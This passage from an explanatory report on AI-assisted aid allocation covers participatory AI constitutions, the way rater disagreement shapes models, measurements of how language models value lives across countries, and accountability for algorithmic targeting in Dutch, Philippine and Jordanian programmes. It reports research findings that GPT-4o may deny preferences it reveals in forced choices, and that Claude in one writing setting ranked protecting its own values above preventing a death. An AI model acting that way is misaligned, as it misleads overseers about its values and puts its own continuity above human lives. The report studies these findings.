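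The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers could not balance it by race with the survey company's tools. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They judged that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42 per cent had not, and in a poor rural district a similar filter could exclude nearly everyone.

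Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own after 30 votes. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants contributed another 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that the training method could not meet, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

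To choose among these, the researchers used *group-aware consensus*. Software sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. A statement's score is the share who agree in one group multiplied by the share who agree in the other:

GAC = *P*(agree | group A) × *P*(agree | group B)

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If 98 per cent of A and 65 per cent of B agree with a statement, its overall support is 87 per cent and its score is 0.98 × 0.65 = 0.64. If 87 per cent of each group agree with another statement, its overall support is the same, but its score is 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.76. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would be included.

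This protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but the result depends on how many groups the software finds. With three groups, 87 per cent support in each would give a score of 0.66, and the statement would fail. The rule protects groups of people who vote alike, and these people don't necessarily share a race, region or income level.

The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They did this to make training more likely to work and the models easier to compare. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

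About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. Both models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and the public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. It also answered some questions that the other model refused, such as whether the moon landing was faked.

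Its answers to political survey questions, however, matched American opinion less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People had asked for an impartial chatbot, and impartiality makes its answers less like their own.

Participants in the experiment judged each principle separately, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the model had to settle any conflicts between them. For an aid fund, settling those conflicts is the hardest part. Most people might agree both that help should go to those in greatest need and that it should save as many lives as possible, but a constitution containing both principles would not tell a model what to do when following them would send aid to different districts.

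The researchers made the final choices about the constitution, and Anthropic decided what to do with it. In 2024 the company said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a larger attempt to turn such views into changes to the Spec. About 1,000 people from 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them living in the United States and others in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices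 in their own language.

Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each and gave reasons. Participants did not vote on the rules. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with that ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

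The 80 per cent figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, which may partly explain why the model's rankings matched participants'. The Model Spec is also vague enough that another model could have interpreted it differently.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

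OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It said the adopted changes would appear in the next version of the Model Spec. It also said it was less likely to change rules with higher authority in the document, which limited the effect of public input on them.

OpenAI had a reason to keep the final decision, since people who rank single answers cannot see what would happen if millions of users got the same kind of answer, for example in a political persuasion campaign. But OpenAI did not ask the participants afterwards whether the proposals reflected what they meant. *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the ways OpenAI gathers public feedback.

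Other international projects have mainly documented disagreement. *The urban right to AI* lists PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), a survey that recorded differences between cultures over how a model should behave. Ali and colleagues cite a study of 15,000 people in five countries (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found that people's preferences varied much more than those of 21 leading language models. An official who consults several models may therefore get similar advice from all of them on a question that divides the public.

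### How raters and disagreement change a model

In Ali and colleagues' experiment with American and German raters, each person judged five exchanges with a chatbot on five qualities, such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters who saw the same answer disagreed in about 85 per cent of cases.

Black participants rated the answers 44 per cent higher for emotional awareness than White participants, and conservatives rated them about 27 per cent higher than liberals did. The researchers then trained models on equal amounts of data from different groups. Models trained on ratings from liberal or White participants scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on ratings from conservative or Black participants. Training on women's ratings made models about 3.5 points less toxic than training on men's.

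These scores came from another language model, GPT-4o mini, which agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time. A lower score for emotional awareness therefore reflects the standards of that model and those experts, and Black raters might still have preferred the model that learned from their ratings. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal with one another, so a model for "women" or "conservatives" does not reflect the views of many people in those groups.

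The researchers also compared five ways of handling disagreement:

| Training data | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's verdict | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed discards most of the data, which probably explains much of that method's poor result. Keeping every rating also gives the model more examples than majority voting does. But averaging leaves only one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping them all, so the amount of data cannot fully explain the results. If one person in three found an answer offensive, the average still reflects that rating, which a majority vote would discard.

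The form of the question mattered too. Ratings on a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 22 per cent more than simple yes-or-no ratings.

### AllotNet's model of moral judgement

AllotNet, Nowak's design for allocating aid, is meant to learn its weights from an online study called Allot. Participants work through 27 dilemmas in about 40 minutes, in English, Russian, Spanish, French, Arabic or Portuguese. The budget never covers everyone. Nowak names the Moral Machine as the study's ancestor, but Allot lets participants do more than pick a side. They can choose one candidate, split the money or refuse all the candidates where the scenario allows it, or skip the question and say why. Some dilemmas appear twice with the same numbers but different wording, which shows how much the wording affects the answer.

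Behind the scenes, software scores each option on seven ethical criteria. AllotNet assumes that people's judgements are mixtures of eight moral outlooks, each of which is a list of weights. The value of option *a* to a participant is

*u*(*a*) = Σ *g*ₖ × (*x*ₐ · *B*ₖ) + a small correction

- *x*ₐ lists the features of the option, including its scores on the criteria.
- *B*ₖ lists the weights in outlook *k*.
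- *g*ₖ is the share of outlook *k* in this participant's judgement. The model estimates it from facts such as country, language, type of device and speed of answering.

The probability of choosing an option is e^*u*(*a*) divided by the sum of e^*u* over all the options.

In an invented case, two outlooks weigh urgency and lasting benefit differently. The first gives them weights of 3 and 1, and the second 1 and 3. Food parcels score 0.9 on urgency and 0.3 on lasting benefit, while seeds score 0.3 and 0.8. For someone who is 70 per cent the first outlook and 30 per cent the second, the parcels total 2.64 and the seeds 2.00, so the model predicts that she will choose the parcels 65 per cent of the time. With the shares reversed, the prediction is 44 per cent.

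Fitting one score to everyone's judgements implicitly combines them by Borda count. Keeping the outlooks separate avoids this, but a programme still has to combine them to decide who gets help.

AllotNet, a single-author preprint by Nowak, tests its model of moral judgement only on synthetic people. Nowak assigned them to eight moral types, generated about 98 million usable choices and checked whether the model could recover the types. It ranked the seven criteria in the right order and recovered most of the grouping. Nowak notes that the test favoured the model because the synthetic people followed the same kind of formula, which real people may not do. Only 12 people have used the questionnaire so far, all before its launch, and Nowak treats their answers as test traffic.

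Nowak ran the household scoring on four real surveys. In three of them, including one from Cox's Bazar, the scores correlated at 0.70 to 0.80 with how well families were eating. In the fourth, from Libya, the correlation was 0.29. These correlations are weak evidence, because diet is one of the inputs to the score and Nowak adjusted the scoring after a first run on the same surveys. They also don't show whether the moral weights match anyone's views.

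Even if public judgements are measured perfectly, payments may not follow the ranking based on them. In a demonstration with 400,000 artificial households, only 384 of the 1,000 with the highest moral scores received anything. The planner selects for the most benefit per dollar, and large families cost more to help, but closing the same relative gap counts no more for a family of eight than for a family of two. One household that lacked 97 per cent of its basic monthly budget got nothing, while another that lacked 6 per cent received $5.90 a month. Respondents who endorsed every weight in the model might still have rejected that result.

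The study may also miss the people with most at stake. According to its ethics application, it will not recruit vulnerable populations, and someone in Cox's Bazar could not take part in Bengali. The seven criteria will remain secret until August 2030, because people who knew how the scoring worked might answer differently. That is a sound reason in an experiment, but the public cannot debate whether the criteria are the right ones until they are released.

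### The charge of false democracy

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh doubts that such exercises deserve to be called democratic. *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial appeal to many values hides a method that still serves one set. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* divides the work into five choices: what counts as a value, where the values come from, how to measure them, how to aggregate them and what makes the process legitimate. In her 2024 talk of the same title, Kasirzadeh said that developers base these choices on implicit assumptions and seldom justify one option over another.

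The evidence supports much of this. Anthropic based its cut-off on the length of its existing constitution, and OpenAI chose the prompts. Ali and colleagues show that such decisions can change the model even when the ratings stay the same.

| Exercise | Who could take part | Who decided what to do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Anyone who visited the website | Nobody had agreed to use it |
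| WeBuildAI | People connected with one charity | The charity's dispatchers |
| Collective constitution | American adults who had heard of generative AI | The researchers and Anthropic |
| Collective alignment | English readers in 19 countries | OpenAI |
| Allot (planned) | Adult volunteers online, in six languages | Whoever runs the aid programme |

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) discusses a broader objection by Schuster and Kilov, who argue that none of the procedures in current proposals is democratic. The paper replies that constitutions and RLHF are not inherently democratic or undemocratic, because both can take input from experts or from the affected public. This is a fair defence of the techniques, but it doesn't show whether any company has used them democratically.

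Defenders can also point out that without these exercises, company staff would write the rules alone or paid raters would settle them one comparison at a time. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than crowdworkers' choices. Huang and colleagues listed their own subjective decisions and published the anonymised votes, so a critic can rerun the selection with a different cut-off. Kasirzadeh holds that there is no single correct way to put pluralism into practice and proposes "value cards" on which developers would disclose their choices. By that standard, an imperfect exercise that discloses its choices is better than one that hides them.

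Critics on the other side think legitimacy is the wrong test. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, so a legitimate process can produce bad rules. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy, meaning public recognition that a system's power is justified, as a separate goal that greater accuracy cannot achieve. Both points apply to aid. A survey might show that most people would give less to an unpopular minority. A fund should refuse to do so, but it would then be relying on its own moral judgement and would owe people an explanation.

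The objection about control is harder to answer. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes aligning a model with people's views from giving them collective control. Collective control depends on who takes part at each stage, which decisions are open to them and how their input affects the outcome. *The urban right to AI* observes that organisations can adopt the suggestions they like while keeping control of the agenda. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) adds that people need a way to object once a system is running, because democratic consent can be withdrawn. OpenAI's participants ranked answers, but they had no collective control or way to object later, and the company decided what followed.

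An aid fund could give up some of that control by promising, before it runs a survey, to adopt any principle that, say, 70 per cent of residents in each affected region support, or else publish a reason for refusing. It would also have to reach people who have no phone and have never heard of AI, as IDinsight's interviewers did in Kenya and Ghana. That takes translators, interviewers and time, which a fund with a fixed budget would have to pay for with money meant for aid. GiveWell's 2019 grant for IDinsight's survey would have paid for about 1,580 of the $300 transfers that GiveDirectly sent in Bangladesh.

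## How language models weigh lives in different places

Public surveys influence only the rules a developer writes down. Language models also pick up leanings in training, and since early 2025 researchers have tried to measure these leanings, including how much weight models give to lives in different places.

### From forced choices to an exchange rate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The researchers asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only the answer A or B. They repeated most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders, because a model with no preference often picks the same letter whichever outcome it stands for.

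They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle of the kind that majority voting can produce.

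To compare lives, the researchers varied the country and the number of people, then fitted a curve for each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *b* is the utility of a single life, since ln(1) = 0, and *a* measures how much the number of lives matters. The exchange rate between two countries comes from the numbers of lives in each that have the same utility.

Suppose the curve for country X is 0.5 ln(*N*) + 1.0 and the curve for country Y is 0.5 ln(*N*) + 0.2. Ten lives in X have a utility of 0.5 × 2.303 + 1.0 = 2.15. Y reaches the same utility when ln(*N*) is (2.15 − 0.2)/0.5 = 3.90, so *N* is about 50. The model therefore treats one life in X as equal to about five in Y.

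Mazeika and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. The model also ranked American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. They note that GPT-4o may deny having such preferences when asked directly. If the ranking is real, it differs from the ordinary tendency to favor people close to oneself, because GPT-4o's developer is American and the model ranked American lives lowest of these four nationalities.

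Because of the logarithm, a small preference for one country can produce a large exchange rate, such as ten to one. When both countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is e^((*b*ₓ − *b*ᵧ)/*a*). In the invented case, halving *a* to 0.25 raises the rate from 5 to about 25, although the gap in value between one life in each country stays the same. A large rate can therefore mean that nationality strongly affects the model's choices or that the number of lives hardly affects them. Some of the people surveyed for GiveWell also hardly responded to the number of lives.

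The rate also depends on scale if the two curves have different slopes. If *a* is 0.6 for country Y and everything else stays as in the first calculation, the results are:

| Lives saved in X | Equally valued number in Y | Lives in Y per life in X |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 8,170 | 0.8 |

The model now favours X in small emergencies and Y in very large ones. A single published rate would hide this reversal.

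Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models treat delay, by offering a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum in one to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve. An adviser that discounted lives the same way could abandon its own long-term plans, as the fund's two managers did when they averaged their rates. But the test used money and delays of at most five years, so it is weak evidence about how models weigh deaths ten years away.

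### Whether the rates survive a change of task

To check their results, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, reworded them, changed the labels and inserted long software logs before the questions, and the utilities barely changed. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues objected that these checks leave out the task the model is performing. An aid agency would ask the model to choose while it was drafting a briefing or a press release, not in isolation.

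The researchers tested five models: two versions of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no writing task. It could reason briefly before answering A or B. The study covered 50 outcomes, including averting one death in each of seven world regions, and collected 122,500 choices per model. A companion test, in which models compared 15 countries on traits such as beauty and democracy, brought the total to more than 1.2 million choices.

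The models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks. Rankings from any two tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, mostly because every model ranked preventing a nuclear war far above receiving a dollar. The order was less stable within narrower subjects, and 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. When Trhlik and colleagues compared each model's two most dissimilar tasks, the rankings of human-life outcomes had an average correlation of 0.71, the lowest of the six subjects. The correlation was 0.42 for Qwen and 0.96 for Claude.

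Claude's order was stable, but the importance it gave to lives varied by setting. When it was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to its own values above preventing a single death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

For the typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of about 1.9. In the companion test, changing the task had a significant effect on 37 per cent of Llama-3.3-70B's comparisons, compared with 10 per cent for paraphrasing and 5 per cent for changing the randomness setting. The differences between tasks are therefore unlikely to be noise.

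These figures do not directly refute the ten-to-one result. Trhlik and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, and their exchange rate is the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set at zero, rather than the number of lives that would balance. Such a ratio can vary widely when one utility is close to zero. But their evidence makes it unsafe to assume that a rate from a bare questionnaire applies inside an agency's software. The fund's choice depends on whether a nearby life counts for more than 1.5 distant ones, so a fairly small shift between tasks could reverse the advice.

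### Whether preferences affect behaviour

A model might consistently choose A over B without that preference affecting anything else it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this happens in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the forced choices, which covered political policies and lives saved, grouped by nationality, religion and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used to fit them, so the orderly rankings found in 2025 also appear in newer models.

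They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked that outcome highly in half the cases and low in the other half. Three other language models judged the texts in pairs without knowing which outcome was tied to each text.

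| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the resulting text |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The 51.2 per cent is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve the writing. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a preference that models reveal in forced choices does not necessarily work as a goal. Because of the cost, they did not test the most advanced models.

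This is reassuring about whether a model might secretly work harder for some nationalities, but less so about the advice it gives, because advisers have to choose between options and the forced-choice test measures such choices. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice on donations followed their preferences, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Mazeika and colleagues had also found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in answer to more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions.

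The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that models hold stable values about distant people. Models rank outcomes consistently when the setting stays the same, and those rankings may carry over into advice. But the evidence does not support the claim that a model assigns the same fixed value to a Pakistani or American life in every task, or that it has a hidden drive to help one group.

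### Dividing scarce goods

An adviser on aid needs a principle for dividing the available resources, as well as a way to weigh lives in different countries. Three studies have compared language models' principles for dividing resources in settings other than aid.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to divide goods fairly among a few people, using problems that an earlier experiment had given to human participants. In one problem, three people value three items differently, and there are 5 units of money to share:

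| Person | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Cara | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Giving Ann item 1, Ben item 2 and Cara item 3 produces values of 45, 40 and 45, and giving Ben the money brings everyone to 45. Fifty-five per cent of the human participants found this solution. It appeared in 8 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, 2 per cent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's or Llama 3's. Across all the problems, the models rarely chose the most equal division unless it had some other advantage. Hosseini and Khanna report that the models tended to give each item in turn to whoever valued it most.

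The results changed when the researchers offered a list of possible divisions. GPT-4o then picked the perfectly equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem, and Claude did so more than 70 per cent of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never did. An official who asks some models for an allocation plan may therefore get a less equal answer than one who gives them a list of options. Part of the difference may reflect skill rather than values, since recognising an equal division is easier than working one out.

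In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 which of two patients should receive a kidney. The models agreed with people when one patient had the advantage on every factor, but often disagreed when the factors conflicted. People generally put age ahead of drinking habits, while many of the models did the reverse, and two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of other factors. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, although most people preferred those with more. A model with a similar preference when allocating aid could overlook the children who rely on a recipient.

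Each model's answers also varied much less than people's did. About 17 per cent of human answers went against the majority's choice, compared with between 0.2 and 6 per cent of each model's answers. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the cases, but models hardly ever did. Such a model would probably give a confident recommendation for Peter Diamond's two villages with equal claims to one pump, and officials reading it would not learn that the claims were equal.

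Extra training can bring a model closer to a chosen group's views. After training on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, one Qwen model predicted their other choices with 77 per cent accuracy, up from 58 per cent. The trained models also began to suggest coin flips, but mostly in cases where people had not suggested them. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match a "citizen assembly", which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73 to 91 per cent. Another language model played all the assembly's members, six American citizens for each question, so an aid fund that copied this method would get simulated donors rather than recipients.

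*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to conflict with Hosseini and Khanna's study. The researchers gave eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, 208 short medical cases, each with two defensible options. The two options promoted different values, drawn from a set of four: the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, the patient's own choice, and justice. Every model chose justice most often, in 57 to 70 per cent of the cases where it was available. Among approaches to justice, the models mostly favoured equal distribution over giving priority to the neediest.

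Zhao and colleagues define "equal distribution" in an unusual way, by whether an expensive treatment is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model that refuses a $2 million therapy is controlling costs as much as sharing equally. In aid, the same tendency could count against a remote village that costs ten times as much to reach, even if its people are the worst off.

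The models' choices also varied with who was making the decision. The odds that they would favour the patient's own choice were nearly six times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. But the researchers did not change the decision-maker within a case, so other differences between the cases may explain some of this gap. Nearly all the justice cases involved committees, so it is impossible to tell how models would apply justice in other settings. GPT-4.1 drafted the cases, although human reviewers checked them.

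None of the three studies concerned humanitarian aid, but a fund could adapt their methods to test its own adviser. Its staff could describe the flood and the drought in the software they use, then swap the place names without changing any numbers. They could also ask for a plan instead of offering a list, add a coin toss, and change who is making the decision. If the recommendation changes with the names, the model is giving weight to something the managers did not ask it to consider.

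### What developers tell their models

Developers also try to guide such choices with written rules. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec several times in 2025. Both documents broadly put the developer's rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's requests. Anthropic's constitution compares the operator to a fairly trusted employer. It says Claude should usually follow an operator's instructions, even when no reasons are given, if a legitimate business might plausibly issue those instructions.

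Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec differ more over people outside the conversation. The constitution asks Claude to care about people it is not working for, and to weigh possible harm to them by how likely and severe it is and how many people it would affect. The Model Spec relies more on rules against helping users harm others, and tells models not to pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative.

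Suppose the fund tells its adviser to consider only the flooded district. A model that followed either document would probably comply, because charities may choose whom to serve, and declining to help the drying region is different from attacking it. Anthropic's wording gives Claude somewhat more reason to mention the 150 expected deaths elsewhere.

On contested moral questions, both companies want their models to describe the main positions fairly rather than argue for their own. The forced-choice tests did not allow this, which may be one reason a model can deny a preference in conversation but show it in its A-or-B answers. A balanced account helps an official who wants to know the arguments for putting neighbours first, but it is less useful to one who needs 40 districts ranked, because any ranking assigns a weight to nearness, even if that weight is zero. Neither company's document sets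 a weight for distance or a discount rate. If the operator does not supply them, the ranking will depend on whatever leaning the model acquired in training.

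## Who answers for an algorithm's allocation

If an AI system ranks a family too low, the family cannot demand an explanation or compensation from the software. A person or an organisation has to answer for the mistake. That could be the engineers who trained the model, the official who approved the list, the agency that ran the programme or the donor that paid for it, and each can blame the others. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for it.

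### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) adds that both sides must generally accept the standard by which the forum judges. For any allocation system, one can therefore ask who has to explain the decision and to whom, by what standard it is judged, and what consequences may follow.

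Much of what agencies call accountability lacks one of these parts. Publishing a model's code makes an agency transparent, but it doesn't require any particular body to examine the code or empower one to act on a fault. Consulting residents before the model is built gives them no power to judge the result. Consequences can include political pressure as well as fines. In many countries an ombudsman cannot punish anyone, but a critical report can lead parliament to put pressure on a minister. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because if none are, the actor is merely providing information.

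Dutch municipalities used a system called SyRI, which combined personal data from several government databases to identify people likely to commit welfare fraud. A coalition of civil society groups sued the state. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the system violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights and ordered the government to stop using it. Few people who receive foreign aid can turn to a court like this one, which made the government justify itself under an accepted legal standard and could enforce its decision.

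### Answering to donors or to recipients

Grant and Keohane distinguish two views of who is entitled to hold the powerful to account. The *participation model* gives this right to the people affected by their decisions, which is close to the all-affected principle. The *delegation model* gives it to the people or institutions that granted the power. A national election can satisfy both, because the voters who choose a government also live under it.

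In foreign aid, the governments that fund an institution and the poor people it affects are different groups. Governments created the World Bank, fund it and control its board, so under the delegation model its staff should answer to them. Grant and Keohane cite Joseph Stiglitz, the Bank's former chief economist, as an official who had to resign after antagonising the American government. But the Bank also says it wants institutions to be more accountable to poor people, and they may not want what the US Treasury wants.

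The conflict can affect how an agency designs a targeting system. Suppose one tightens its identity checks. Payments to families who are not poor fall from 1,000 to 200, but the checks also turn away 2,000 poor families whose papers are out of date. The donor's auditors will see 800 fewer improper payments and may praise the agency. The 2,000 families know something has gone wrong, but they have no say over the agency's budget or its managers' careers. An agency that answers only to its donor therefore has a reason to make this change, even if its managers care about poor families.

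Grant and Keohane list seven ways to hold power to account in world politics. Superiors can discipline staff, member states can supervise an organisation, funders can withhold money and courts can enforce rules. Investors and customers can go elsewhere, similar organisations can withdraw their cooperation, and bad publicity can damage a reputation. Recipients of aid can seldom use any of these directly. A refugee who dislikes one agency's food programme usually has no alternative, and her complaint will damage the agency's reputation only if someone with an audience repeats it.

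### When someone else speaks for the recipients

On the standard view, holding someone accountable includes punishing them if they fail in their duties without a good excuse. In *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein argues that weak people cannot punish strong organisations, and that the inequality between them will not disappear soon. She therefore proposes *surrogate accountability*, in which a third party, such as a newspaper or a human rights group, holds the organisation to account on behalf of people who cannot do so themselves. She argues that this can provide some of the benefits of ordinary accountability but is usually inferior to it.

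The surrogate may misjudge what people want, choose cases that appeal to its own supporters, or lose interest and move to another country. The people it speaks for depend on it to protect them from another organisation, but they usually cannot dismiss it. Even if it wins, they have no more power than before.

A surrogate can misjudge what the people it represents want. *Accountability-by-proxy in transnational non-state governance* examines schemes that promote labour rights, most of which rely on consumers and activists to hold the managers to account on workers' behalf. In some cases the workers appeared not to welcome what the managers did for them. An aid agency could make the same mistake if campaigners persuaded it to abandon a phone-based model over privacy concerns when the recipients would rather be paid quickly. A surrogate can reduce this risk by asking the people concerned what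 they want and publishing their answers, including those that contradict its campaign.

### The typhoon trigger in the Philippines

In the Philippines, the Red Cross uses a machine-learning model to release money before a typhoon strikes. *The Changing Face of Accountability in Humanitarianism* (van den Homberg, Gevaert and Georgiadou, 2020) examines who answers for the model. Van den Homberg works for 510, the Netherlands Red Cross data team that developed it, so the paper is partly an insider's account.

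The model predicts whether a typhoon will completely destroy more than 10 per cent of the houses in each municipality. The developers trained it on 27 past typhoons, using about 40 variables such as wind speed, rainfall, slope, roofing and poverty. When the forecast reaches the agreed level, a Red Cross emergency fund pays for early action, such as strengthening houses, evacuating livestock and paying people to harvest crops early. The Red Cross approved the plan in November 2019 and activated it a month later for Typhoon Kammuri. The model selects the municipalities, and local committees help select the households within them.

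The developers made choices that could change who got help. They preferred a model that raised false alarms to one that missed real damage. They left out some signs of vulnerability because nobody had collected the data for every municipality. For others, they used a substitute, such as the number of households living rent-free on their plots as a sign of informal settlement. Staff of the German and Philippine Red Cross took part in the critical decisions and checked the predictions against their own experience, which often led to changes.

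Several bodies could question these choices. The developers published the code and submitted the model to a UN data centre and academic journals for review. A Red Cross validation committee had the most power, because the plan could not draw on the emergency fund without its approval. It asked for a few minor changes and approved the plan for two years. After an activation, the national societies must evaluate how well the trigger worked and submit a revised plan. The German Foreign Office, which funded the programme, also required an evaluation.

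Residents had much less power. They helped choose the early actions through workshops and simulations, and evaluators later asked for their views. But van den Homberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody was explicitly accountable to residents while the plan was being drawn up. None of the bodies they describe allowed a municipality to reject the model, or a family to claim help it had been wrongly denied because of the model.

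The standard also depended on who was judging the staff. The Red Cross does not ask a national society to return the money if the trigger is met and the typhoon then turns away, so it judges staff by whether they followed the plan. A family whose house collapsed in a municipality the model left out would judge them by the result.

Even a forum with power needs to understand what it is judging. Decision-makers received maps of the expected damage 72 hours before a typhoon's landfall and treated them as exact, although the accompanying text explained the uncertainty. Families missing from the data may not even know that an algorithm has excluded them, and so may have no reason to complain.

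### Jordan's cash transfers

Jordan's Takaful programme gives cash to poor families, with financing from the World Bank. The National Aid Fund, a government agency, first applies basic eligibility rules. An algorithm then ranks the remaining applicants using 57 social and economic indicators, including car ownership and the use of water and electricity. It is similar to a proxy means test, so errors are likely even if the software works as intended.

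The campaign group Human Rights Watch criticised the programme in *Automated Neglect* (2023). Families told its researchers that the indicators misrepresented their lives. A car can count against a family, for example, even if it is old and the family needs it to fetch water. The agency did not publish the full list of indicators and their weights, so a rejected applicant could not tell which fact had lowered her ranking or whether it was wrong. Human Rights Watch recommended moving towards universal benefits, which people would receive without having to prove they were poor.

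Jordanian officials defended the ranking as a way to direct limited money to the poorest families. The World Bank also defended targeting, and said universal social protection remained a priority. Their argument about cost has some force, because the same budget divided among everyone would give each poor family much less, but it does not justify keeping the weights secret. Applicants might lie if they knew the formula, as seems to have happened in Colombia, but the agency could still tell each family which facts it had recorded and let them correct mistakes.

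As a surrogate, Human Rights Watch could publish its findings and ask for a reply, but it could not make the agency or the Bank change the formula. The agency answered to Jordan's government, which had to meet the Bank's financing terms, and the Bank answered to its member states. Jordan has to repay what it borrows, so the public, including people the programme turned away, may eventually help pay for it.

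| | Dutch fraud detection | Philippine typhoon trigger | Jordanian cash transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to explain | The Dutch state | Developers and Red Cross societies | The National Aid Fund and the World Bank |
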